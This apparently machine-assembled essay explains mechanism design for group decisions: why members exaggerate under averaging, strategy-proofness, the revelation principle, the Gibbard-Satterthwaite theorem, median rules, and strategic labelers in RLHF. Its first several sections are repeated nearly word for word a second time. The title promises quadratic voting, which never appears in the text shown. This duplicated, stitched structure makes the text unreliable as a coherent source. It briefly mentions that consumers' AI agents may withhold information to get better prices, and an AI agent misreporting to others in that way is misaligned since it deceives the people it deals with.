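# Getting group members to report honestly how much they care: priced mechanisms and quadratic voting

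## Why members exaggerate, and what an honest mechanism must achieve

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for group decisions when each member privately knows what the outcome is worth to them and can misstate it. A recurring problem is how to learn the strength of people's preferences as well as their direction. A vote can show that two neighbours want a road and a third does not, but not that the third will lose her house. Asking people how much they care works badly, because a member who exaggerates gains influence and gives up nothing. Economists have designed rules that put a price on strong claims to address this. The same problem arises when a group uses an AI delegate, a system that collects members' reports and bargains or decides on the group's behalf.

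### What happens when reports are free

Ana, Ben and Chloe may have to give up some of one thing they value, X (woodland, say), to get more of another, Y (housing, say). Ana would accept 2 units of Y for one unit of X, Ben would want 4, and Chloe would want 9. These numbers are their exchange rates, meaning how many units of one value a person or group will accept for giving up one unit of another. Their delegate needs a single rate for the group before it can bargain, so it averages the three and gets 5.

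Suppose each member wants the group's rate to be as close as possible to their own. Chloe can then do better by exaggerating. She wants an average of 9 and expects the others to report 2 and 4, so the three reports must add up to 27. She reports 21 and gets the average she wants.

Ana and Ben now have reason to exaggerate too. If the delegate accepts no negative numbers, the best they can do is report 0 each, which pulls the average down to 7. Chloe then reports 27, which brings the average back to 9. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015) modelled this kind of escalation in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* and found that only outside limits on the permitted reports can end it. If reports are limited on one side only, the member who leans furthest towards the unlimited side does best. Here that is Chloe, since reports have a floor of 0 and no ceiling.

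A ceiling on reports changes the result but doesn't make members report honestly. If the delegate accepts only reports from 0 to 10, Ana reports 0, Chloe reports 10, and Ben reports 2, which brings the average to his own rate of 4. With a ceiling of 20, Ana and Ben report 0 and Chloe reports 20, so the average is about 6.7. Whoever picks the ceiling therefore strongly influences the group's rate. The delegate also learns little about members' true rates, because a member whose true rate is 1 would report 0, just as Ana does.

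Puppe and Rollmann (2021) tested this behavior in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, a laboratory experiment in which groups of five divided a fixed budget among three projects. When the proposals are averaged, theory predicts that every member, with at most one exception, will propose something at the edge of what the rules allow. Participants largely did so when the best strategy was easy to identify, and less often when it was hard to work out.

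A popular fix is to throw out the most extreme reports before averaging. LIBOR, for years a benchmark for interest rates, was a trimmed average of banks' estimates of what they would pay to borrow, and Rausser and colleagues point to the manipulation charges and huge settlements that followed. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023) shows formally and in experiments that voters keep polarising their reports at all but the most extreme levels of trimming.

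Trimming as far as possible leaves only the median, the middle report. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that nobody can pull the median towards their own view by misreporting. In the example, the median is 4 whether Chloe says 9 or 21, even if 21 is the truth. Her exaggeration has no effect because the median doesn't depend on how far away she is, but the delegate wanted to know that too.

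### The yes-or-no version

Most of the theory is easier to follow with a single offer. Suppose an outside party offers 6 units of Y for one unit of X. That is more than Ana and Ben require and less than Chloe requires, so Ana and Ben favour the deal and Chloe opposes it. Their exchange rates do not determine how much the deal matters to each of them. Suppose it is worth +$30 to Ana, +$20 to Ben and −$40 to Chloe, and rejection is worth $0 to everyone. The size of a member's gain or loss is their preference intensity, as distinct from which option they prefer.

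If the delegate adds up honest reports, it gets +10 and accepts. If Chloe reports −60, it gets −10 and rejects. She avoids a loss of 40, but the other two miss out on a combined gain of 50. Ana could have prevented this by claiming +50, and Chloe could have reported an even lower number.

A majority vote would avoid this weakness, because Chloe loses two to one and a false ballot doesn't help her. But it would still accept the deal if her true loss were 60 and the group as a whole stood to lose.

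Whether people overstate or understate how much they care depends on what they expect to pay for their report. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that people asked about a public good, such as clean air, would find it in their interest "to pretend to have less interest in a given collective activity" than they have, because a high report may bring a high bill. Chloe pays nothing for her report, so she overstates. A good payment rule has to charge enough to prevent overstatement without causing understatement.

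### What to ask of a mechanism

A mechanism is a rule that turns members' reports into a decision and sometimes payments. The idea comes from Leonid Hurwicz. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) surveyed his work when he won the Nobel prize. Averaging the three exchange rates and summing the three dollar values are both mechanisms without payments.

Analyzing payments requires a way to compare money with the decision itself. The usual assumption is **quasilinear utility**, under which member i's payoff is vᵢ(d) + tᵢ, where vᵢ(d) is the value to i of decision d and tᵢ is the money i receives, negative if i pays. Money is assumed to be worth the same at every level of wealth. If the group accepts the deal, which Chloe values at −40, and she receives 43, her payoff is −40 + 43 = +3, whether she is rich or poor. This is a strong assumption when members' wealth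 differs a great deal.

The **efficient decision** is the option with the largest sum of members' true values. Accepting yields 30 + 20 − 40 = 10 and rejecting yields 0, so accepting is efficient. Ana and Ben therefore gain enough to compensate Chloe, although efficiency does not make the decision fair to her. If Ana pays 26 and Ben pays 17, Chloe gets 43, and the three end up ahead by 4, 3 and 3. If the group rejected instead, no set of payments among the three could make all of them better off than that.

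A mechanism is **strategy-proof** if honest reporting is each member's best choice whatever the others report. Summing fails this test. When the others report +30 and +20, Chloe ends up at −40 if she is honest and at 0 if she reports −60. One such case is enough to fail, even though honesty would serve her just as well if Ben reported +5 (the honest sum would then be −5, and the delegate would reject the deal anyway).

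A weaker standard is **Bayes-Nash equilibrium**, in which each member's strategy is best on average, given the others' strategies and a shared belief about members' values. Economists call this shared belief a common prior, and it takes the form of a probability distribution over those values.

Suppose Chloe thinks Ana's and Ben's values are equally likely to add up to 50 or to 30, and expects both of them to be honest. If she is honest too, the deal goes through half the time and she loses 20 on average. If she reports −60 instead, she always blocks the deal and loses nothing, so summing fails the weaker standard as well. Now suppose the delegate charges 25 for any report of −50 or lower. Blocking the deal for certain then costs Chloe 25, which is more than the 20 she loses on average by being honest, so she does better to be honest. But if she finds out that the others' total is 50, she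 will lose 40 by being honest and is better off paying the 25. Honesty is therefore her best reply given her beliefs, but not in every situation she might face. It also depends on the delegate having set the fee with the right beliefs in mind.

**Budget balance** means that payments among members sum to zero, so the group loses no money and needs no outside subsidy. The budget balances if Ana pays 26 and Ben pays 17 to Chloe, but not if a fee of 25 leaves the group.

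The last requirement, the **participation constraint**, is that no member does worse by taking part than by staying out. If the group accepts the deal and pays Chloe nothing, she ends up at −40. This violates the constraint if staying out would have left her at 0, but not if the others could have traded away the X without her, because then she would have lost the 40 anyway. Applying the constraint therefore requires specifying what happens to a member who stays out.

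These requirements can conflict. Hurwicz showed in 1972 that, in a standard exchange economy, no strategy-proof mechanism that satisfies the participation constraint can guarantee an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Much of the later work is about which requirement to relax.

### The revelation principle

A designer who wants a better rule than summing could consider ballots, auctions, several rounds of offers and many other mechanisms. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms, in which members simply report their private values. Any outcome that members reach in an equilibrium of some mechanism is also the outcome of a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

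The capped version of averaging shows how the proof works. Suppose the members are in an equilibrium where a member with a rate of 9 reports 10 and a member with a rate of 4 reports 2. The delegate can ask for true rates and do the exaggerating itself. When Chloe says 9, it enters 10 for her, and when Ben says 4, it enters 2 for him. If Chloe claimed a rate of 4, the delegate would enter 2 for her. She could have reported 2 under the old rule and chose not to, so she gains nothing by lying. The same is true of every other false claim.

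The revelation principle is very useful for proving what cannot be done. If no honest direct mechanism achieves some outcome, no mechanism of any kind achieves it in equilibrium. The best-known negative result about honest mechanisms is the theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, on voting without payments. But making a mechanism honest does not improve its outcome. For example, the honest version of capped averaging still gives 4 with a ceiling of 10 and 6.7 with a ceiling of 20.

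The revelation principle also does not guarantee that members will play the honest equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that honest reporting need not be the only equilibrium, and the others may be much worse. Even the median has this problem. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all report 50, none of them can move the median alone, so none has a reason to change. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that a designer can rely on the principle in every environment only by assuming that members will play whichever equilibrium the designer likes best.

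When members' values are independent and utility is quasilinear, Whitmeyer shows how to adjust the payments so that honesty becomes the only equilibrium, while the designer does almost as well as before. The adjustments average out to zero for a member when the others are honest, and they give some member a reason to depart from any other pattern of reporting. They may have to be large, and to calculate them the designer needs to know how likely each possible value is.

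The principle also assumes that thinking takes no effort. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) describes a game in which computation lowers a player's payoff and reporting private information truthfully to a mediator is never an equilibrium. That seems relevant to a member who would need a week to work out what six units of Y are worth to her.

### Mistakes, and what AI changes

Everything so far assumes that members know their own values. Often they do not, or cannot put them into words, and no payment rule will fix that. If Chloe wrongly believes that the deal would cost her 60, she will report −60 even under a strategy-proof mechanism, and the group will turn down a deal worth having.

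*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) measured errors of this kind. In the study, 267 American adults made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent to choose for them in similar problems. Participants had a reason to write accurately, because the agent's choices could determine their bonus. An agent working from the instructions matched 71% of a person's later choices, slightly less than the 74% matched by an agent working from the earlier choices. An agent given only two observed choices did as well as one given the instructions. Instructions written by an AI in the same position did about as well as the choice data, which suggests that the shortfall came from people's difficulty in describing what they want.

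Watching what people choose may therefore be a better way to learn their values than asking them, but they can still exaggerate. A member who knows that the delegate is watching, and that its conclusions affect other people's interests, can tailor her choices to influence it as easily as she can tailor what she writes.

This is worth taking up now because it has become much easier to ask people what they want. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents reduce the effort of eliciting preferences enough to make practical market designs that once existed mainly in theory. For example, some methods of matching workers to jobs need each person to rank a very long list of options, which few people will do by hand. An agent could derive the ranking from a paragraph describing what the person wants, or notice that a house-hunter keeps favouring homes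 near parks.

I think this is right about cost, but cost was only half of the problem.

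## Why members exaggerate, and what an honest mechanism must achieve

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for group decisions when each member privately knows what the outcome is worth to them and can misstate it. A recurring problem is finding out how strongly people care about an outcome, as well as whether they want it. A vote can show that two neighbours want a road and a third does not, but not that the third will lose her house. Asking people how much they care works badly, because a member who overstates gains influence and gives up nothing. Economists have therefore designed rules that attach a price to strong claims. Any group that uses an AI delegate, an AI system that collects members' reports and bargains or decides on the group's behalf, faces the same problem.

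### What happens when reports are free

Ana, Ben and Chloe may have to give up some of one thing they value, X (say, woodland), to get more of another, Y (say, housing). Ana would accept 2 units of Y for one unit of X, Ben would want 4, and Chloe would want 9. These numbers are their exchange rates, meaning how many units of one value a person or group will accept for giving up one unit of another. Their delegate needs a single rate for the group before it can bargain, so it averages the three and gets 5.

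Suppose each member wants the group's rate, which is the average of their reports, to be as close as possible to their own. Chloe wants a rate of 9 and expects the others to report 2 and 4. If she reports 21 instead of 9, the three reports add up to 27 and the average is exactly 9.

Ana and Ben now have reason to exaggerate downwards in response. If the delegate accepts no negative numbers, the lowest they can each report is 0, which pulls the average down to 7. Chloe then reports 27, which brings it back to 9. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, modelled this kind of contest and found that only externally imposed limits on reports can end it. If reports are limited on only one side, the member who leans furthest towards the unlimited side does best. Here that is Chloe, because reports have a floor of 0 but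 no ceiling.

A ceiling on reports changes the result without making anyone honest. If the delegate accepts only reports from 0 to 10, Ana reports 0, Chloe reports 10, and Ben reports 2 to bring the average to his true rate of 4. With a ceiling of 20, the reports are 0, 0 and 20, and the average is about 6.7. So whoever picks the ceiling strongly influences the group's rate. The reports also lose most of their information about members' true rates, because a member whose true rate is 1 would report the same 0 as Ana.

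A laboratory experiment partly confirms this behavior. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had groups of five divide a fixed budget among three projects. When proposals are averaged, theory predicts that all but at most one member will propose something at the edge of what the rules allow. Participants largely did so when the best strategy was easy to identify, and less often when it was hard to work out.

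A popular fix for exaggeration is to discard the most extreme reports before averaging. LIBOR, for years a benchmark for interest rates, was a trimmed average of banks' estimates of what they would pay to borrow. Rausser and colleagues point to the manipulation charges and large settlements that followed. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023) shows formally and in experiments that voters keep polarising their reports at all but the most extreme levels of trimming.

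Trimming taken to its limit leaves only the median, the middle report. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that nobody can pull the median towards their own view by misreporting. In the example, the median is 4 whether Chloe says 9 or 21, and it would still be 4 if 21 were the truth. The median resists exaggeration because it does not depend on how far away Chloe is, which was part of what the delegate wanted to know.

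### The yes-or-no version

Suppose an outside party makes a single offer of 6 units of Y for one unit of X. That is more than Ana and Ben require, so they favour the deal, and less than Chloe requires, so she opposes it. Their exchange rates do not determine how much the deal matters to each of them. Suppose it is worth +$30 to Ana, +$20 to Ben and −$40 to Chloe, and rejecting it is worth $0 to everyone. A member's preference intensity is the size of this gain or loss, as distinct from which option the member prefers.

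If the delegate adds up honest reports, it gets +10 and accepts. If Chloe reports −60, it gets −10 and rejects. Chloe avoids a loss of 40, but the other two miss out on a combined gain of 50. Ana could have prevented this by claiming +50, but Chloe could have reported an even lower number.

A majority vote would not have this weakness, because Chloe would lose two to one and could not help herself by voting falsely. But it would also accept the deal if her true loss were 60 and the group as a whole would be worse off.

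Whether people overstate or understate how much they care depends on what a report costs them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for that year's Nobel prize in economics, quotes an argument that Paul Samuelson made in 1954 about public goods such as clean air. Samuelson thought it was in each person's interest "to pretend to have less interest in a given collective activity" than they really have. People understate when a high report may bring a high bill, but Chloe overstates because she pays nothing for her report. A payment rule has to charge enough to stop her from overstating without tempting anyone to understate.

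### What to ask of a mechanism

A mechanism is a rule that turns members' reports into a decision and sometimes payments. The idea goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, one of the 2007 laureates. Averaging the three exchange rates and summing the three dollar values are both mechanisms without payments.

To analyze payments, we need a way to compare money with the decision. The usual assumption is quasilinear utility, under which member i's payoff is vᵢ(d) + tᵢ, where vᵢ(d) is the monetary value i places on decision d and tᵢ is the payment i receives, negative if i pays. This assumes that money is worth the same to a member at every level of wealth. If the group accepts the deal, which Chloe values at −40, and she receives 43, her payoff is −40 + 43 = +3, whether she is rich or poor. The assumption is strong when members' wealth differs greatly, and what could replace money is a separate question.

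The efficient decision is the option with the largest sum of members' true values. Accepting yields 30 + 20 − 40 = 10 and rejecting yields 0, so accepting is efficient. It may still be unfair to Chloe, who loses 40, but Ana and Ben gain enough to compensate her. If Ana pays her 26 and Ben pays her 17, Ana ends up ahead by 4, and Ben and Chloe by 3 each.

A mechanism is strategy-proof if honest reporting is each member's best choice whatever the others report. Summing is not strategy-proof. When the others report +30 and +20, Chloe ends up at −40 if she reports honestly and at 0 if she reports −60. One such case is enough to fail the test, even though honesty would serve her just as well if Ben reported +5, because the honest sum would then be −5 and the delegate would reject the deal anyway.

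A weaker standard is Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each member's strategy is best on average, given the others' strategies and a common prior. A common prior is a belief that all members share about the probability distribution of members' values.

Suppose Chloe thinks Ana's and Ben's values are equally likely to add up to 50 or to 30, and expects both of them to be honest. If she is honest too, the deal goes through half the time and she loses 20 on average. A report of −60 always blocks it and costs her nothing, so summing fails the weaker standard as well. Now suppose the delegate charges 25 for any report of −50 or lower. Blocking the deal for certain then costs Chloe 25, while honesty costs her 20 on average, so she does better to be honest. But if she finds out that the others' total is 50, honesty will cost her 40 and she is better off paying the 25. Honesty is therefore her best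 reply given her beliefs, but not in every situation she might face. It also depends on the delegate having set the fee with the right beliefs in mind.

Budget balance means that payments among members sum to zero, so the group loses no money and needs no outside subsidy. The payments of 26 from Ana and 17 from Ben balance because Chloe receives the full amount, whereas a fee of 25 that leaves the group breaks the balance.

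The participation constraint requires that no member do worse by taking part than by staying out. If the group accepts the deal and pays Chloe nothing, she ends up at −40. She would rather have stayed out if that would have left her at 0. But if the others could have traded away the X without her, she would have lost the 40 anyway, and taking part did her no harm. So applying the constraint requires specifying what happens to a member who stays out.

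Hurwicz showed in 1972 that, in a standard exchange economy, no strategy-proof mechanism that satisfies the participation constraint can achieve full efficiency, where no one can be helped without hurting someone else. Much of the later work is about which requirement to relax.

### The revelation principle

A designer looking for a better rule than summing can choose from many mechanisms, such as ballots, auctions and several rounds of offers. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms, in which members report their private values. Any outcome that members reach in an equilibrium of some mechanism is also the outcome of a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

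The capped version of averaging illustrates the proof. Suppose that in equilibrium a member with a rate of 9 reports 10 and a member with a rate of 4 reports 2. The delegate can instead ask for true rates and do the exaggerating itself, entering 10 for Chloe when she says 9 and 2 for Ben when he says 4. Chloe would not gain by claiming a rate of 4, because the delegate would then enter 2 for her, which she could have reported under the old rule but chose not to. The same reasoning applies to every other false claim.

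This principle is very useful for proving what is impossible, because if no honest direct mechanism achieves some outcome, then no mechanism of any kind achieves it in equilibrium. The best-known result of this kind is Gibbard's theorem, on voting without payments. But the principle does not improve the outcome. The honest version of capped averaging still gives 4 with a ceiling of 10 and 6.7 with a ceiling of 20.

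The revelation principle also doesn't guarantee that members will play the honest equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that honest reporting need not be the only equilibrium, and the others may be much worse. This can happen even when the group uses the median report. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all report 50, whatever they actually want, none of them can move the median alone, so none has a reason to change their report. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, shows that a designer can rely on the principle in every environment only by assuming that members will play whichever equilibrium the designer likes best.

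Whitmeyer shows that when members' values are independent and utility is quasilinear, the designer can adjust the payments so that honesty is the only equilibrium and still do almost as well as before. The adjustments average out to zero for a member when the others are honest, but under any other pattern of reporting they give at least one member a reason to change their report. They may have to be large, and to calculate them the designer needs to know how likely each possible value is.

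The principle also assumes that thinking takes no effort. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) describes a game in which computation reduces a player's payoff and reporting private information truthfully to a mediator is never an equilibrium. This seems relevant to a member who would need a week to work out what six units of Y are worth to her.

### Mistakes, and what AI changes

Everything so far assumes that members know their own values. Often they do not, or cannot put them into words, and no payment rule will fix that. If Chloe wrongly believes that the deal would cost her 60, she will report −60 even under a strategy-proof mechanism, and the group will turn down a deal worth having.

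Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured errors of this kind. They had 267 American adults make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. The agent's choices could determine the participants' bonus, which gave them a reason to be accurate. An agent working from the written instructions matched 71% of a person's later choices, compared with 74% for an agent working from the earlier choices. Instructions written by an AI in the same position did about as well as the choice data, which suggests that the difficulty lay in people's ability to describe what they want.

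A delegate may therefore learn more by watching what people choose than by asking them. But a member who knows that the delegate is watching, and that its conclusions will shape a group decision, can exaggerate through her choices as easily as in writing.

This is worth taking up now because it has become much easier to ask people what they want. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents make preferences so much easier to elicit that market designs once confined mainly to theory become practical. For instance, some methods of matching workers to jobs need each person to rank a very long list of options, which few people will do by hand. An agent could derive the ranking from a one-paragraph description.

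Questions that take little effort do not change what Chloe gains from her answers, even if the delegate serves its members faithfully. Shahidi and colleagues themselves expect that consumers' agents may withhold information to get better prices. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues on a similar problem in training AI models. People who give feedback can have reason to misreport their preferences when the training combines that feedback in a way that amounts to a Borda count, a rule that awards points by rank.

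AI may also make exaggeration easier. Dietrich and List observe that whether members manipulate when they can depends partly on how much they know about the others' judgments and partly on whether they care about being truthful. Participants in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment exaggerated less when the best strategy was hard to work out. A member's own AI adviser would presumably work it out for her in seconds.

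## Why honest reporting fails without payments

Averaging gives members a reason to exaggerate. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every rule without payments has the same weakness. The exceptions are narrow, and the useful ones do not depend on how much members care.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose the group can trade away all of its woodland, two thirds of it, one third or none. Each member ranks the four options, and the delegate gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order of rank. This method is called the Borda count. Ana and Ben want to trade as much as possible, and Chloe wants to trade as little as possible.

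| Woodland traded | Ana | Ben | Chloe, honest | Total | Chloe, false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3 | 0 | **6** | 0 | 6 |
| Two thirds | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | **7** |
| One third | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If everyone is honest, the group trades all the woodland, which is Chloe's worst outcome. If she pretends that trading two thirds is her first choice, that option wins by 7 points to 6 and she keeps a third of the woodland. Shah's lecture slides, *Voting II*, give a similar example and quote the rule's inventor replying to his critics: "My scheme is intended only for honest men!"

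The theorem rules out a cleverer way of counting. It applies to any voting rule that meets these conditions:

- At least three options can win.
- Members may have, and may submit, any ranking of the options.
- The ballots settle on a single winner, and chance plays no part.

Any such rule is either a dictatorship, where one particular member always gets her favourite possible outcome, or open to manipulation, meaning that a member can sometimes do better by misreporting.

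### A proof for two members

Shah gives a short proof for two members that shows why. Suppose Ana and Ben must choose between trading all, half or none of the woodland. Assume that honesty is always each member's best choice and that each option wins for some pair of ballots. We want to show that one of them must be a dictator.

A strategy-proof rule must have a property called strong monotonicity, which means that a winning option still wins if members change their ballots without moving it below any option they had ranked it above. To see why, suppose Ben makes such a change and the winner switches from "half" to "none". If his old ballot was honest, it must have ranked "half" above "none", or he would have gained by submitting the new one. His new ballot must also rank "half" above "none", because the change kept "half" above everything it had been above. But then someone whose honest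 ranking was the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one, so the rule would not be strategy-proof.

It follows that an option cannot win if both members rank some other option above it. Suppose "none" won although both members ranked "half" higher. Now suppose both change their ballots to put "half" first and "none" second. "None" still wins, because neither member has moved any option from below it to above it. But "half" won for some other pair of ballots, and changing those ballots to the new ones moves no option above "half", so "half" must win too. This is impossible because the rule picks a single winner.

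Suppose the two disagree. Ana ranks the options *all*, *half*, *none*, and Ben ranks them *half*, *all*, *none*. *None* cannot win, because both prefer *half*. Assume *all* wins (if *half* wins, swap the two members' roles). Now Ben moves *all* to the bottom and reports *half*, *none*, *all*. *None* still cannot win. *Half* cannot win either, because Ben would then have gained by lying. So *all* wins even though Ben ranks it last. He cannot rank it any lower, so by monotonicity *all* wins whenever Ana ranks it first.

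Next, suppose Ana ranks the options none, half, all, and Ben ranks them half, none, all. By the same reasoning, either Ana can secure none by putting it first, or Ben can secure half by putting it first. Ben cannot secure half, because if he put half first while Ana put all first, both options would have to win. So Ana can secure none. Swapping half and none in this argument shows that she can also secure half, which makes her a dictator. The proof fails with only two options because this step needs a third.

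### Why scores do not help

Chloe could express the intensity that a ranking leaves out by scoring each option or writing down what it is worth to her, but Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to these methods too. It covers all game forms, meaning any procedure in which members choose actions and the actions determine the outcome. Scoring from 0 to 100, written pleas and several rounds of haggling are all game forms. Unless a game form has a dictator or at most two possible outcomes, it cannot guarantee every member an action that is best whatever the others do.

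Even when there are only two options, a strategy-proof rule without payments or chance cannot respond to how strongly members feel if their rankings stay the same. Suppose that the group trades half the woodland when Chloe calls her preferences mild and none when she calls them strong. She prefers none to half in both cases, so she will always call her preferences strong, even when they are mild.

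### Leaving the decision to chance

That argument doesn't apply to rules that use chance. Someone who cares strongly about her first choice may accept a gamble that a person with the same ranking but milder feelings would refuse. Offering different gambles could therefore, in principle, reveal how strongly people care.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, examined rules that turn ranked ballots into a probability for each option. Some of these rules are strategy-proof. For example, the group can draw one ballot from a hat and adopt its first choice, draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them, or toss a coin to decide which of these methods to use. Gibbard called these examples unattractive, then proved that every strategy-proof rule of this type is a random mixture of rules that either give one member all the influence or limit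 the result to a fixed pair of options. If the group also refuses to adopt any option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, the only strategy-proof rules left are those that pick a dictator at random.

Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that stated intensities do not help, a question Gibbard's result had left open. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. Members may report a number for every option, and an option must win for certain if it is everyone's favourite. With three or more options, the only strategy-proof rules that meet this requirement are still random dictatorships, in which each member's chance of deciding is fixed in advance.

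If Ana, Ben and Chloe had equal chances of being the dictator, the group would accept the deal from the earlier example two thirds of the time, whether it cost Chloe $40 or $40,000. A random dictator also never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Dutta and colleagues describe a group of 1,000 people who all have different favourites but share the same second choice. That second choice has no chance of winning, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite.

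Hylland's result has an exception. Other strategy-proof rules exist if each member's values for any two options must either be equal or differ by at least some minimum amount. As that minimum shrinks towards zero, any sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship wherever it converges.

### Limiting the options or the preferences

With only two options, majority rule is strategy-proof, and so is a rule that requires two thirds or unanimity. But none of these rules takes account of how much members care, and someone has to choose the two options. If the members choose them from a longer list, the whole procedure has three or more possible outcomes, and Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies again.

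Dropping the assumption that members might have any ranking at all does not always avoid dictatorship. Economists usually assume that preferences are continuous, so that a tiny change in the outcome never causes a jump in its value, and convex, so that people tend to like a mixture at least as much as the extremes. These restrictions are not enough when a group chooses the amounts of at least two public goods, which are goods that everyone shares, such as parks. Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that if members may have any continuous and convex preferences over these amounts, every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. *Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms for Economies with Public Goods* (Moreno and Moscoso, 2010) extends this result to groups whose members also own private goods.

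This result applies to a group that chooses how much shared woodland and shared housing to have, when the two amounts can vary separately. It does not apply if a member's utility is always the value of the public goods plus the value of her private holdings. Quasilinear utility has this form, which is why the payments in the next section can work.

The other exception is a choice along a single line, such as the group's exchange rate. A member has **single-peaked preferences** if she has one favourite point on the line and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. The two-member proof fails here because its last step needs Ben to submit a ballot that ranks none first, all second and half last. Someone with single-peaked preferences would never rank half last, because it lies between the other two options.

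In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied rules in which each member reports only her favourite point. Taking the median of these points is strategy-proof. With rates of 2, 4 and 9, the median is 4, as before, and neither Ana nor Chloe can move it closer to her favourite rate by misreporting.

Moulin also showed that if a strategy-proof rule treats all members alike and never picks a point that everyone would want to move in the same direction, it must be a median of members' reports, possibly with fixed reports that the designer adds beforehand. If the designer adds 6 and 8, for example, the five numbers are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and the group's rate becomes 6. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves versions of Moulin's results for any set of points on a line, so they also hold if members may report only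 whole numbers.

### What the median costs

Suppose each member loses $1 for every unit of distance between the group's rate and their own. The median then minimises the group's total loss. At a rate of 4, Ana loses $2, Ben loses nothing and Chloe loses $5, for a total of $7. Any other rate would give a higher total.

Now suppose Chloe loses $10 per unit, while Ana and Ben still lose $1. The median is still 4, but the total loss is now $52, $50 of it Chloe's. At a rate of 9, Ana would lose $7, Ben $5 and Chloe nothing, for a total of $12. Moving from 4 to 9 would save Chloe $50 and cost Ana and Ben $5 each, so she could easily compensate them. The median would remain at 4 even if Chloe lost $1,000 per unit.

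The delegate could count Chloe's report three times. The median of 2, 4, 9, 9 and 9 is 9, and the rule is still strategy-proof as long as the delegate fixes the weights without asking members how much they care. If it asks, everyone will claim to care a lot. Fixed weights work only if the delegate has some other evidence of who has more at stake.

### The same problem in training AI models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on choices that people, called labelers, make between pairs of its outputs. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when labelers have different values and each wants the finished model to suit them. In its setup, each labeler puts a weight on every feature of an output. A labeler who strongly prefers one output picks it almost every time, and one who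 slightly prefers it picks it a little more than half the time. The choices therefore show how strong preferences are, and labelers can exaggerate by choosing as if their weights were different.

The paper shows that two existing methods for combining conflicting preferences can be manipulated. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of the labelers' total value, while MaxMin-RLHF maximises the value to the worst-off labeler.

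Two labelers compare two outputs, each scored on two features. Output A scores ½ on both features, and output B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. The first labeler cares only about the first feature, and the second labeler only about the second. If both are honest, A is worth ½ to each, for a total of 1, and B is worth ¾ to the first labeler and nothing to the second. Pessimistic Social Welfare therefore picks A. If the first labeler instead pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, her reported value for A drops to 0. A's total falls to ½, below B's ¾, so B wins and the value she actually gets rises from ½ to ¾.

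The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if the other labeler cares equally about both features. The method favors whoever seems worst off, so a labeler gains by pretending that A is worthless to her.

In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper, a single dishonest labeler makes the group lose almost all of the value it could have had. She claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, including her, but that comes with an output she slightly prefers. Pessimistic Social Welfare then picks that output.

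Making the method strategy-proof also reduces the total value it can guarantee. Without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case, where k is the number of labelers. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. If one labeler is a dictator, her favourite output may be worthless to everyone else, even though her second choice is nearly as good for her and is everyone else's favourite. Choosing the dictator at random does not avoid the loss, because labelers may all have different favourites but share a second choice, as in the group of 1,000.

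Payments might help, and other researchers have adapted them to RLHF, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think they are often impractical. They instead propose Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which estimates each labeler's weights from their choices, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then selects the behavior that does best under the least favorable weights within those margins.

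This works only if the model can show more or less of one feature without changing the others. That is a strong assumption, since more detailed answers, for example, are usually longer. Even if it holds, the method is only approximately strategy-proof, because errors in the estimates leave labelers some incentive to lie. The bound on what they can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

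The method also discards most of the information about intensity. If the estimates were exact, the model would show as much of a feature as possible when its median weight was positive and as little as possible when the median was negative, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

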